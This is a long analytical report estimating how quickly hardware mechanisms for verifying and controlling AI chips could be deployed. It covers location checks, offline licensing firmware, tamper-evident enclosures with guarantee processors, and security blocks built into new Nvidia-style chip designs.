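According to Transformer, developers have already demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100, using landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary, but it shows that a chip already on sale can take part in this kind of verification and that rented servers can do the timing. The demonstration probably used the attestation functions that Nvidia ships with the chip, since an H100 rejects firmware that Nvidia has not signed and none of the accounts mentions help from Nvidia.

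If so, outside developers could build a basic version themselves. A version that runs by default on every chip would still need Nvidia's involvement. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work for the company. IAPS put the cost at under $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is now developing its own location software. The accounts of the prototype do not give its accuracy, its error rate or the number of chips tested, so it is little help in estimating how long testing would take.

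### How many existing chips the software can cover

A chip without attestation cannot prove which chip it is, and software cannot add a trustworthy factory-installed key after sale, so attestation-based checks can cover only chips that already support attestation. Intel (2026) lists two Nvidia chips that its attestation service supports, the H100 from the Hopper generation and the B200 from the later Blackwell generation. *cgpu-attest*, an independent toolkit from doflink, adds the H200 and other Blackwell models, but support for AMD's chips is only planned. Neither list includes Nvidia's A100, from the generation before the H100, although US export controls also cover it. Estimates should assume that A100s need another kind of check and that AMD's chips need a separate estimate.

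Suppose a country has 100,000 controlled chips. If 75% support attestation, owners install the software on 80% of those, and 90% of the resulting chips can reach a landmark, the system covers 54,000. Better software might raise the last two percentages, but only newer chips can raise the first. The chips that owners leave out are the ones most likely to matter, because a smuggler has a strong reason not to install the software.

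### Offline licensing by firmware update

Petrie's design for offline licensing needs more new firmware than a location check does. The chip checks for a valid stored licence at start-up and whenever its meter runs out, and it does not work without one. Before starting work, it records the licence's number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite.

Nvidia's published description of the H100 includes Secure Boot and rollback protection, from which Petrie inferred that the chip also has suitable protected memory. The manufacturer would still have to write the licence checks, connect the meter to a reliable way of halting the chip, and make sure that no workload can bypass the meter. Petrie could not tell from public documents how much protected memory was free, but he thought there might be only tens or hundreds of unused bits. A shortage could change the design.

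Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. If each licence permanently used up one bit and 100 bits were free, the chip would run out of licences after about two years. To last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, and probably more, because the chip loses any unused allowance when it is switched off. Longer licences weaken control, since an owner whose permission has ended can keep using the chip until the current licence runs out. His alternative is for the chip to request new permission each time it starts. This needs no record of old licences, but it makes the system more complex and requires a regulator's server that can answer whenever a chip restarts.

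Only the manufacturer can sign this firmware, so outside engineers can design it and look for flaws but cannot install it on a normal chip. The proposal has the regulator approve licences with its own key, because a manufacturer might hesitate to refuse its customers. The regulator's public key is part of the same signed file, so only the manufacturer can replace it with another regulator's. A government could order the company to do the work, but the company's engineers would still have to do it.

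Petrie allowed 6 months for a robust version and 12 for deployment, which leaves about half a year for outside review, release and installation. That is a tight schedule, because a faulty licence check could halt an entire data centre, whereas a faulty location check produces a false alarm. The first release would also need unusually careful testing, because owners who never install corrections can go on exploiting a flaw in a signed version.

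New chips could ship with the firmware installed and older versions blocked. For chips already sold, Petrie suggested legal orders, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Attestation could then show which owners had complied. None of these measures would persuade a smuggler who already has the chips and does not expect to buy more openly. The 12-month figure for existing chips therefore applies to cooperative owners.

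### Keys in the owner's hands

Location checks and firmware licences both rely on secrets inside a machine that the owner controls. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. An owner who extracted a key could have another device answer the landmark, and the response time would then indicate that device's location rather than the chip's. Petrie acknowledged that physical attacks could also defeat his licensing firmware.

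The disagreement is over how much such attacks would cost per chip. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key sits on the chip itself and is very hard to remove. He expected physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat on thousands of chips. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every one. If smuggling a chip brings in an extra $10,000, an attack is worthwhile only if it costs less than that per chip. Neither Petrie nor Tee and Happel give a measured cost, so an estimator cannot yet say whether attacking an H100 would be worthwhile.

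Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences that affect the order in which its parts finish a task. They tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s. One run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 98.5%. This is promising for a small group, but in a fleet of a million chips, the 1.5% error rate that the interval allows would misidentify 15,000. Each run also took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who found a way to run the test 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Someone would have to record each chip's fingerprints before sale, and Tee and Happel still need to show that the fingerprints stay stable with age, transport and temperature. Fingerprinting is therefore a research project, and the one-year estimates do not include it.

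Even without this protection, software can be useful against cautious opponents. Brass and Aarne expected an imperfect location check to deter owners who fear discovery, and probably most covert opponents, especially if officials also had a register of where each chip should be. Against an opponent who does not mind being caught, they expected only higher costs and occasional detections. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise presents firmware measures as a way to reduce smuggling, alongside export controls. Petrie and colleagues note that better physical protection for the identity key would make location checks much more trustworthy, but this requires added hardware.

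## Estimating tamper-evident enclosures and added security processors

Companies can also add protected hardware around an unmodified accelerator. This takes longer than a firmware update but avoids the wait for a new chip, and outside engineers can do more of the work. FlexHEG is the most detailed plan of this kind. Its guarantee processor would check what the accelerator does, and an enclosure around both would keep the owner from interfering. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure is 1–3 years away and a deployed system 2–4 years away. Both estimates depend on engineers solving several problems specific to modern accelerators and on someone funding the work.

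### What the guarantee processor can observe

A guarantee processor can check only what it can observe, which could include the accelerator's memory, the instructions it receives, its network traffic, its operation counters and its power use. Power readings are hard to falsify without altering the machine, but they show only roughly what work the accelerator is doing. Memory and network traffic provide much more detail, so designers want access to that data without redesigning the chip. Petrie and Aarne discuss several places in existing servers where this might be possible.

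| Place for the processor | What it could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the accelerator's memory | It has to keep up with very fast traffic, and cloud companies already use their own cards |
| Plug-in server management module | Power use and other board data, and possibly memory | It is off the main data path, so an owner can falsify its readings more easily |
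| Card in a spare expansion slot | Possibly memory | A skilled owner may be able to falsify what it reads |

They consider the network card the most promising place for the guarantee processor, because modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and operators can swap in another manufacturer's card. The guarantee processor would then act as an interlock, a component that data must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. Engineers can treat the accelerator as a black box, so they could adapt the design to new chips without learning the chips' trade secrets.

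Suppose a rule limits the total computation that goes into one model. An owner could evade it by dividing a large training run into stages and declaring each one as a separate small job. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the interlocks pass on a record of past work together with the data:

1. The operator switches the accelerator off and on to clear its memory, and the interlock opens a log with a new session number and a count of zero.
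2. The interlock raises this count as its accelerator works.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends out data, the interlock attaches the whole log.
4. The receiving interlock copies any sessions missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would count A's operations twice. A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With a separate entry for each accelerator, A reports 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take up only about 30 MB.

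Data from outside the system could conceal earlier work, so either an auditor would have to approve it or the rules would have to delay its use. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per job and a three-month delay, an owner who split a run of 10²⁷ operations into ten stages would wait more than two years.

The count is wrong if data can travel between accelerators without passing an interlock, and on current machines most data can. An H100 exchanges up to 900 GB per second with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink connections, while the fastest network cards carry about 100 GB per second to other servers. A designer could put all the accelerators that share NVLink connections in one enclosure and count them as a single unit, or encrypt the links. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all memory traffic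 about 11%, though dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently.

Nvidia has since built link encryption into its own products. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. This protects data from anyone tapping the links, but it presumably also prevents an outside guarantee processor from reading the traffic unless Nvidia gives it access. A guarantee processor that read the accelerator's memory instead would face a similar problem, because the version of confidential computing available in April 2025 blocked direct memory access by other companies' devices.

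### The enclosure and its response to tampering

An enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack. One way to detect a break-in is to run a thin conductor back and forth through the walls and measure its electrical properties, which change if a drill cuts it. Another is to measure how radio waves travel inside the box, although researchers had used only metal probes to test the prototype that Petrie and colleagues cite. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage attacks and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors running while the machine is switched off or in transit.

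Some enclosures would need no battery. The device inside derives its secret key from small irregularities in the enclosure wall, a technique known as a physically unclonable function, so breaking the wall destroys the key. However, deriving the key can take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. Some attacks might succeed within those seconds, so this method may still need active sensors.

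An enclosure that only protects evidence about past work can respond to a break-in by deleting the keys, which stops the device from signing false statements. Each accelerator could also send a regular "all OK" signal, and inspectors would visit any accelerator whose signal stopped. If the enclosure enforces limits on future use, it has to disable the accelerator before the attacker can reach the guarantee processor.

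One way to make an accelerator self-destruct is to put microscopic fuses throughout it, but the manufacturer would have to build them into a new chip. Large capacitors are better suited to existing boards because they can send a destructive voltage through critical parts with only simple additional circuits. Petrie and Aarne also describe a more experimental option, a reactive material called nanothermite that would burn the chip's surface. A retrofit can therefore include self-destruction, but this adds a battery, a trigger and safety tests, which the estimate of 1–3 years for a tamper-evident enclosure does not cover.

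### Changing the rules after sale

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them. If five governments hold keys and the threshold is three, the processor checks each signature against its list of signers, ignores duplicates and installs the update once it finds three valid signatures. A small change within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than replacing all the software. An update could also change the list of signers or the threshold.

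Owners could decline an update they disliked, so the system could require a periodic licence that names the oldest version still allowed. A short licence period brings new rules into force quickly but makes more work for operators, especially at sites with no internet connection. Those sites could receive licences through a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction.

Some owners will want protection against rules that become steadily stricter. Designers could include a permanent basic version of the rules that any owner can return to, such as one that only limits the number of connected accelerators. If researchers later found a security flaw in that version, nobody could force owners to install a fix. The signature check is simple, and Petrie and Aarne set it out in about a page of sample code. Governments could take much longer to agree on signers and a basic version,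 and the engineering estimates don't include that time.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Makers of security modules have protected small processors in this way for decades. The US government tests such devices under the FIPS 140 standard, whose highest rating is level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating, from IBM and the company Private Machines. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes one of them, the ENFORCER SRX1, as a complete server certified to level 4 of an earlier version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. Nobody has publicly broken the current devices, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM model.

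These products show that a tamper-responsive enclosure can work, but not how long it would take to develop one for an accelerator. Their makers publish little about the protective features. Petrie and colleagues also point out that accelerators give off far more heat, may have more connections or more delicate ones, and reach temperatures that could upset the sensors' calibration.

Heat limits where the wall can go. Petrie and colleagues considered a 700 W chip with an area of 820 mm², cooled from outside through a copper wall 2 cm thick. Copper conducts 401 W per metre for each degree of difference, so the temperature difference across the wall is:

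(700 W ÷ 0.00082 m²) × 0.02 m ÷ 401 W/(m·°C) ≈ 43 °C

If the outside of the wall were at 20 °C, the chip would run at about 63 °C, which is acceptable. But Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 W, which over the same area would mean a difference of 73 °C between the chip and the outside of the wall. The actual difference would be lower because the B200 spreads its heat over more silicon, but thick walls become less practical as power rises. Engineers could instead put the cooling inside the enclosure, with a sealed liquid loop that passes heat to a second loop at the wall. Air-cooled machines would need openings, perhaps filled with metal foam that lets air through but blocks tools.

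Larger enclosures are easier to design because they need not fit closely around one type of chip, but they are harder to maintain. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 2.5% chance of getting through a year without a failure, and about 13 accelerators would have failed after four years. The operator would have to install spares in advance or let technicians open the rack, and an owner could use a repair visit to disguise tampering. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in a rack like the NVL72, which connects its accelerators through central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's chips, where one failed device disrupts the routes around it. A large enclosure also gives an attacker access to many accelerators through a single breach.

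False alarms matter most when the enclosure destroys its contents. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per year, an operator with 100,000 individually enclosed accelerators would lose about 100 working ones annually. Some designs deliberately raise this risk. In the proposal by Petrie and colleagues, losing both external and battery power triggers the tamper response, so leaving a working accelerator unplugged until its battery ran flat would ruin it. They also require that nobody be able to trigger the response in many machines at once, since an attacker could use that ability to disable data centres.

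To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% per year, engineers would need about 3,000 enclosure-years without a false alarm, such as 3,000 enclosures running for a year. More test units would shorten the trial, but more staff would not. A pilot with 50 units could find common faults, but it could not support a promise of such a low rate to the owner of a large data centre.

### Trust in the added parts

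For cases where rival governments both have to trust the added guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and scanning randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. Another option is to buy three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result. A smuggler could also divert some accelerators before anyone attached the guarantee processor. Pairing the accelerator and processor cryptographically, so that neither works alone, would prevent this, but it would probably require the chip designer's help.

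Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose avoiding the shared processor. They cite the survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They also note that a flaw inserted during manufacture cannot be patched later. In their design, a device on the data centre's outside connections records a fingerprint of all traffic, which inspectors can later compare with the operator's records. Passive optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment.

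They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. That is far less than the flexHEG plan would cost, but the device covers a whole site, cannot disable an accelerator, and depends on physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection leaves the building. It suits a treaty that allows inspections, but would do little about smuggled chips.

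### Which tasks can overlap

Petrie and Aarne divide the flexHEG work into four projects and list what each one needs from the others. Adding integration and attack testing gives the following order:

| Task | Work that can start at once | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Cooling tests and trials of seals on existing servers | Nothing, though later changes to the processor may alter its size and openings |
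| Guarantee processor | Circuit design and a study of existing network cards | Physical protection from the enclosure |
| Records of computation | Prototypes on ordinary programmable network cards | A trustworthy guarantee processor |
| Rule-checking software | Tests on records from standard AI software | A final format for the records |
| Integration | Agreement on connections between the parts | Working versions of all four |
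| Red-team testing, in which hired experts attack the system | Attacks on separate parts | A complete system for the decisive test |

Integration and red-team testing can overlap with little else, so they affect the finishing date more than their size suggests. Suppose the slowest of the four projects takes 18 months, and integration and red-team testing take 6 months each. The system is ready after 30 months, well within the range of 2–4 years. If the testers get through the enclosure wall, and engineers need 9 months to redesign it and 6 to test it again, the total becomes 45 months, which leaves 3 months for installation before the 4-year upper limit.

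Changing the size of the enclosure can also delay other work. A team that moves from one accelerator per enclosure to a full rack has to redo the cooling, the repair procedure and the assumptions about which links need encryption. Petrie and Aarne recommend early research into how often accelerators need maintenance and how far operators could reduce it. This research is cheap compared with the hardware work and would help teams choose an enclosure size.

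### The plan for 2025

In August 2024, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set the project's first public deadline. It forecast that "a consolidated R&D effort" could demonstrate "compelling prototypes" of guaranteeable chips by the end of 2025. The deadline applied to prototypes, not to generally available chips, and depended on a large, coordinated project. The memo names no author, so the forecast cannot be assumed to be that of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who hosts it on his website.

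The goal was still ambitious. The memo rated the necessary parts at levels 2 to 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale and aimed to bring all of them to at least level 7 by the end of the project. Level 7 means that a prototype works in its intended setting. The memo excluded the security of the assembly chain, so even full success would have left part of the trust problem unsolved.

In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, Dalrymple (2025), a co-author of the interim report, divided the question of feasibility into six smaller problems and said that they were "still not all completely solved". In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a later proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the report, asked for about $30 million over three years. They aimed first for a prototype at level 5 or 6, after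 which industry would take over most of the development. This plan allowed more time than the 2024 memo for a less finished result, and is probably more realistic.

### Funding and progress up to 2026

The money available in 2024 was far below what the plan required. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, of which $2.7 million was to come from the investor Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson. The recommendations included:

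- $1.34 million for two projects at Earendil, one on security layers and one on standards
- $1.23 million for Amodo Design
- $1.02 million for research at four US universities
- $461,000 for TamperSec

The fund warned that some grants might not go ahead, so these figures are what donors intended to pay. Petrie and Aarne later put the cost of a major outside project at $10 million to $100 million. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year, $4.1 million pays for about 16 person-years of work, while their four projects need 52 to 92.

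The shortfall was probably larger for the processor and its software than for the tamper-evident enclosure. TamperSec's grant and Earendil's security-layers project together come to $1.24 million, or about 5 person-years at the same rate. If both went to physical protection, that is within the 2–10 person-years Petrie and Aarne estimate for the enclosure. The remaining $2.86 million would pay for about 11 person-years on everything else, which they expect to take 50 or more.

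The team demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues had described a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. The power-measuring prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in 2025 tested the part of the design that needs the least access to the accelerator. It did not show that a guarantee processor could keep up with a network card's traffic or that a sealed accelerator could stay cool. These gaps may explain Ansari's low readiness rating for flexHEG.

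The forecaster who estimated 6–12 years for tamper-proof chips wrote in early 2026 that flexHEG work appeared to have stalled and that no flexHEG project was active. That seems right for the complete system. None of the later publications describes a combined enclosure and interlock, and Ammann and Dalrymple's proposal would have made little sense if a comparable programme had already been under way. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the 2025 reports, which was a much smaller commitment than funding the hardware would have been.

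Work on separate parts continued. The same forecaster described TamperSec as developing physical protection that operators could add to existing servers, and Earendil as developing a mechanism to destroy hardware when someone tampers with it. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues cited work from that year on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators, and their reference list links to TamperSec's website. This suggests the company was still active about 18 months after the grant round, but it is not evidence that TamperSec had passed an independent attack test or sold an enclosure, so it should not shorten an estimate by much.

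Commercial demand may help more than further grants. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect AI models even under physical attack, and for shielded racks, which mainly stop radio signals from leaking out. Petrie and Aarne expected companies to develop tamper resistance to protect models, so they gave it lower priority in their own plan. But AI companies buy such equipment only to keep thieves out. Commercial products could supply the walls and sensors, but someone else would still have to fund the guarantee processor and the tests against a hostile owner.

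Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2–4 years starts from the launch of a major project, and the 2024 grants were too small to count as one. If a fully funded project began in January 2027, their estimate would put deployment between January 2029 and January 2031, two to four years after the date by which they wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use.

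## Estimating features built into new chip designs

Designers can also build a governance feature into the accelerator itself, where an owner cannot unplug it. The feature's schedule then depends on the chip's. Designing the circuits may take only months, but waiting for a chip design that can still accept them can take years. The wait depends on how long a design cycle takes, when a design stops accepting new parts, and how much of the silicon the feature changes.

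### The stages of a design cycle

A major change to Nvidia's designs reportedly takes three years, which the table below divides into stages. The stage lengths are planning assumptions that fit this total, and any of them could differ by several months in a real project.

| Stage | What happens | Length | Months in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The company decides what the chip must do and for whom | 4 months | 0–4 |
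| Architecture | Architects divide the chip into blocks and give each an area, a power budget and connections | 7 months | 3–10 |
| Logic design | Engineers describe each block's circuits in code | 12 months | 8–20 |
| Verification | Engineers simulate the design to find errors | 14 months | 10–24 |
| Physical design | Engineers place the transistors and route the wires between them | 10 months | 14–24 |
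| Tape-out | The designer sends the finished design for manufacture | One date | 24 |
| Fabrication | The foundry makes the masks, prints the chip layer by layer and packages the first samples | 4 months | 24–28 |
| Testing | Engineers look for faults in the samples and qualify the chip for servers | 5 months | 28–33 |
| Volume production | The foundry and server builders raise output | 3 months to large shipments | 33–36 |

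A mask is a patterned plate that the foundry uses to print one layer of the chip. Done one after another, these stages would take 59 months, but they take 36 in the example because the teams overlap their work. For instance, verification begins while engineers are still writing the later blocks.

Public dates allow a check on only the last part of this example calendar, the nine months between tape-out and the start of volume production. On 24 August 2025, *Nvidia Rubin architecture taped out with six chips at TSMC* (Ali, 2025) reported the tape-out of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. Three days later, Nvidia's chief financial officer told investors that the chips were "in fab" (transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). In early June 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the platform was in full production (The Next Web, *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*).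 The interval is at least nine months, and longer if the tape-out happened well before the report.

A chip can be in "full production" before customers receive systems that contain it. Smith (2022), in *H100 Hopper Accelerator Now in Full Production*, noted that Nvidia described the H100 this way on 20 September 2022. At the time, the company expected server makers to ship the first systems in October and its own flagship system to follow in the first quarter of 2023.

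### When a design closes to new blocks

If a government wants the chip in the example to include a circuit that checks licences, someone must decide during specification who signs the licences, how long each one lasts and which attackers the circuit must withstand. During architecture, the circuit needs an area, a power budget and a connection to something it can halt. Month 10 is the natural deadline, because by then the architects have settled what the chip contains and how the parts connect.

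Between months 10 and 14, the company might still be able to add a small, self-contained block that it has already used in another chip, but engineers would have to change the neighbouring blocks and repeat some simulations. After month 14, they would also have to move circuits they had already placed, which would delay the whole accelerator. A company with billions of dollars of orders is unlikely to accept that delay voluntarily, so in practice it would leave the block for the next generation.

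This deadline falls long before the chips go on sale. A law passed in month 12 that applied to chips shipped in month 36 would give the industry two years' notice but would still come too late to affect the design. Lawmakers who want a new circuit in a particular generation have to act while that generation is little more than a list of requirements.

### Yearly releases and three-year cycles

In August 2025, Nvidia described its pace as "an annual product cadence". A company whose chips each take three years can release one every year by working on several at once. For example, it might have one design in its first year, another approaching tape-out and a third in fabrication or testing.

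The time from a request to large shipments is the part of the cycle that remains after the design closes, plus the wait for the next design to reach that point:

36 − 10 + (0 to 12) = 26 to 38 months

If releases came every two years, the range would be 26 to 50 months. More frequent releases shorten the delay from missing a deadline but don't lower the 26-month minimum. Assuming that yearly releases mean a one-year design cycle would understate even that minimum by more than a year.

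Some yearly releases may also leave less room for new features than others. Nvidia launched its Ampere architecture in 2020, Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Ali reported plans for Rubin Ultra a year after Rubin. If Rubin Ultra reuses most of Rubin's circuits, designers may be able to change one block but not make changes across the chip. Estimates for features that need chip-wide changes should use the two-year range.

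On the example calendar, Rubin would have closed to new blocks around July 2024, about six months after CNAS published its report on secure chips. If opportunities to add blocks come once a year and a company agreed to a new block in October 2026, large shipments of chips with that block would begin between December 2028 and December 2029. Even the shortest wait is longer than two years, the low end of Scher and Thiergart's range for new chips.

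### Three depths of change

Some built-in features don't need a new circuit block. A chip's transistors are at the bottom, connected by many layers of metal wiring above them. Engineers can write new firmware for existing circuits, change some of the wiring, or add new transistors.

| Depth of change | What engineers can do | Planning range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of an existing block | Give an existing security processor a new task | 6–16 months | Start of firmware work to general release |
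| Change to some metal layers | Correct connections or use spare gates | 3–6 months | Known change to corrected production |
| New block | Add a licence checker, protected meter or sensor | 26–38 months | Agreement by the designer to large shipments |

Reusing existing features avoids the design cycle and takes an estimated 6 to 16 months. The low end is the time *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* allows for robust licensing firmware, and the high end comes from Nvidia's experience with confidential computing.

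For a metal-layer change, engineers keep the transistors in place and replace only the masks for some of the wiring. Many designs include spare gates for this purpose, and a foundry can sometimes add the new wiring to wafers that already have their transistors. The 3–6 month range assumes one or two months each for design, processing and testing. The change can use only the transistors already present. It could alter which signal a meter counts or connect a dormant circuit, but a complete signature checker needs thousands of gates and would probably not fit.

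An accelerator company can shorten logic design by getting a new block from a specialist supplier. An engineer at Rambus, which sells security processors, told Semiconductor Engineering that these processors can run a full networking stack, so they could make authenticated location measurements part of a chip's start-up. The accelerator company would still have to place the block, connect it to the rest of the chip and test what happens when a check fails. O'Gara and colleagues considered retrofits more promising than approaches that need significant changes to accelerator designs, because those approaches could take several years to reach production.

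The 26–38 month estimate also excludes any time researchers still need to invent or test the block before the architects can use it.

### Confidential computing, from announcement to general release

Nvidia's confidential computing is the closest public precedent for a large security feature in an accelerator. Its main dates are:

- 22 March 2022: Nvidia's *The New Engine for World's AI Infrastructure* (2022) announces the H100 and lists confidential computing among its features.
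- October 2022: server makers are due to ship the first H100 systems.
- July 2023: Nvidia opens early access to the feature.
- February 2024: Nvidia (2024) issues release notes for the general version.
- 25 April 2024: Nvidia announces the general release on its developer site.
- 24 September 2024: Microsoft offers the feature to all customers of its Azure cloud, as Hande (2024) announced in *General Availability*.

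The general version came 23 months after Nvidia announced the chip and about 16 months after the first systems were due. Buyers of early H100s had the circuits for more than a year before they had a finished feature. Nvidia explains that it had to write new secure firmware and microcode, add protected paths to its driver and set up a way to verify attestation reports. The feature also needed server processors with matching protections, and one such Intel processor was still available only to selected customers during early access, so some of the delay may have been outside Nvidia's control.

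In the first general version, Nvidia allowed only one GPU in each virtual machine, an isolated software environment on a server, and warned that the software could not yet replace its encryption keys during a session. Nvidia later released a mode that protects eight GPUs and the four switches between them. Its announcement lists an operating system version from April 2025, so the mode probably came about three years after the H100's announcement. The new mode dropped encryption on the links between the GPUs to improve speed.

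These dates leave out the work before March 2022, when the H100's design was already complete. Nvidia had also built up the security features over several generations. Nvidia says its Volta chips introduced firmware authentication and that Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions and defences against induced faults. Hopper then added a hardware root of trust, the protected circuit from which the chip's other security checks start. If the H100 followed the three-year example calendar, its specification began around the start of 2020, a little over four years before the general release of confidential computing.

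This case suggests that the silicon for a new governance block would be ready before the feature worked. Nvidia took 9–16 months to get from first systems to usable software. Adding that to the 26–38 months for the silicon gives 35–54 months. A company that wrote the software during fabrication and testing could finish sooner, and Nvidia may have given this feature a low priority. But a governance feature would also have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner. Nvidia left the H100's memory unencrypted because it considered the memory secure against "everyday physical attack tools", but a smuggler with a laboratory might have better tools.

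The precedent also shows that existing features can be hard to reuse. When confidential computing is fully on, the H100 disables all its performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer secret data. A regulator therefore could not use those counters to measure a chip's work while this mode protects the owner's data. Engineers would have to design a separate protected meter or accept some leakage.

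### The Blackwell mask correction

Nvidia's Blackwell shows how quickly a leading company can correct part of a chip when it has strong reasons to hurry. Nvidia unveiled the chip in March 2024 and sent samples to customers in its second fiscal quarter, which ended in late July. In early August, The Information reported a design flaw that could delay the chips by three months or more (Fortune, 2024). On 28 August, Nvidia's chief financial officer confirmed that the company had changed the GPU's mask "to improve production yield", the share of chips that work (The Next Platform, 2024). *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4* (Tom's Hardware, 2024) describes the correction as a new version of some of the chip's layers.

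Nvidia scheduled the production increase for its fourth fiscal quarter, which began in late October 2024. TrendForce (2024) relayed a report that the corrected chips would enter mass production in late October and ship early the next year. Corrected production was therefore due about three months after the first public report of the flaw. The whole repair presumably took longer, because Nvidia's engineers would have found the flaw before the press did.

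The exact delay is unclear because accounts of the original schedule differ. TechCentral reported that Nvidia first planned to ship in the second quarter, while Fortune reported an original plan to ship in the second half of the year. Nvidia also produced low-yielding chips to meet demand while it worked on the correction, so the two versions overlapped.

This case supports the low end of the range for a partial mask change, but it is much weaker evidence about adding a feature. Huang said the chip worked but had a low yield because of the flaw, and that the correction required no change in function. Engineers already knew what a correct chip should do and had tests for it. A new security function would need its own tests, and the designers would have to show that it did not slow the chip or stop it without cause. They would also need people to attack it, and a successful attack could require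 another round of masks.

### Reduced chips for export

Chip companies routinely sell one design in several versions. Smith describes two H100 products that use the same piece of silicon. The faster one has 132 working processor clusters and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 900 GB per second, while the slower one has 114 clusters and exchanges data at 600 GB per second. Disabling clusters also lets a company sell chips in which those clusters have manufacturing faults.

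Nvidia used the same flexibility after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2022, restricting chips partly by how fast they exchanged data. About a month later, Nvidia disclosed the A800, a version of the A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 GB per second. The H800, a reduced version of the H100, had followed by March 2023. New rules in October 2023 covered both products. Roughly four to six months after that, in early 2024, Nvidia's next version for China, the H20, reached the market.

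Some of the work may have started before the rules appeared. US officials had told Nvidia in late August 2022 that exports of the A100 and H100 to China would need a licence, so the A800 may have taken more than two months instead of one. The H20 was a larger change than the A800, but it still took far less time than a design cycle.

The reduced chips show that a manufacturer can respond to a rule within months when complying means reducing performance. The circuits already exist, so engineers can permanently switch some of them off in the factory and confirm that the chip stays below the limit. A licence check has to switch the same circuits off and on again, accept genuine licences and reject all false ones. It also needs keys, a service to issue licences and a way to handle lost connections. An estimate for offline licensing based on the A800's lead time would leave out nearly all of this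 work.

Companies might combine factory performance limits with licensing. If a chip already had a trustworthy licence check, the factory settings that separate one product from another could determine how much performance the chip loses when a licence expires. The reduced chips can therefore help estimate the lead time and cost of the throttle in a licensing system, but not of the licence or the meter.

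All three precedents come from Nvidia. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own chip projects, each with its own cutoff date for adding new design blocks. A requirement for all accelerators would have to allow time for the slowest project.

### Thousands of licence checks in one chip

Petrie's proposal for embedded off-switches is a demanding test of these estimates, because it changes the chip in thousands of places. A single licence check gives an attacker one target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead spreads many independent security blocks through the accelerator. Each one controls a small operation that the chip cannot do without, such as sending a packet of data left or right according to its address. A block works in the following way:

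1. It starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry and raises its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and the block halts its part of the chip at zero.

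The block holds no secret key, so an attacker gains nothing by reading its contents. The main physical attack is to edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. If an attacker had to alter 5,000 blocks per chip and each edit took a minute, 10,000 chips would need about 95 years of machine time. A hundred machines could finish in about a year, but Petrie also argues that most such tools cannot resolve features as small as those on the newest chips.

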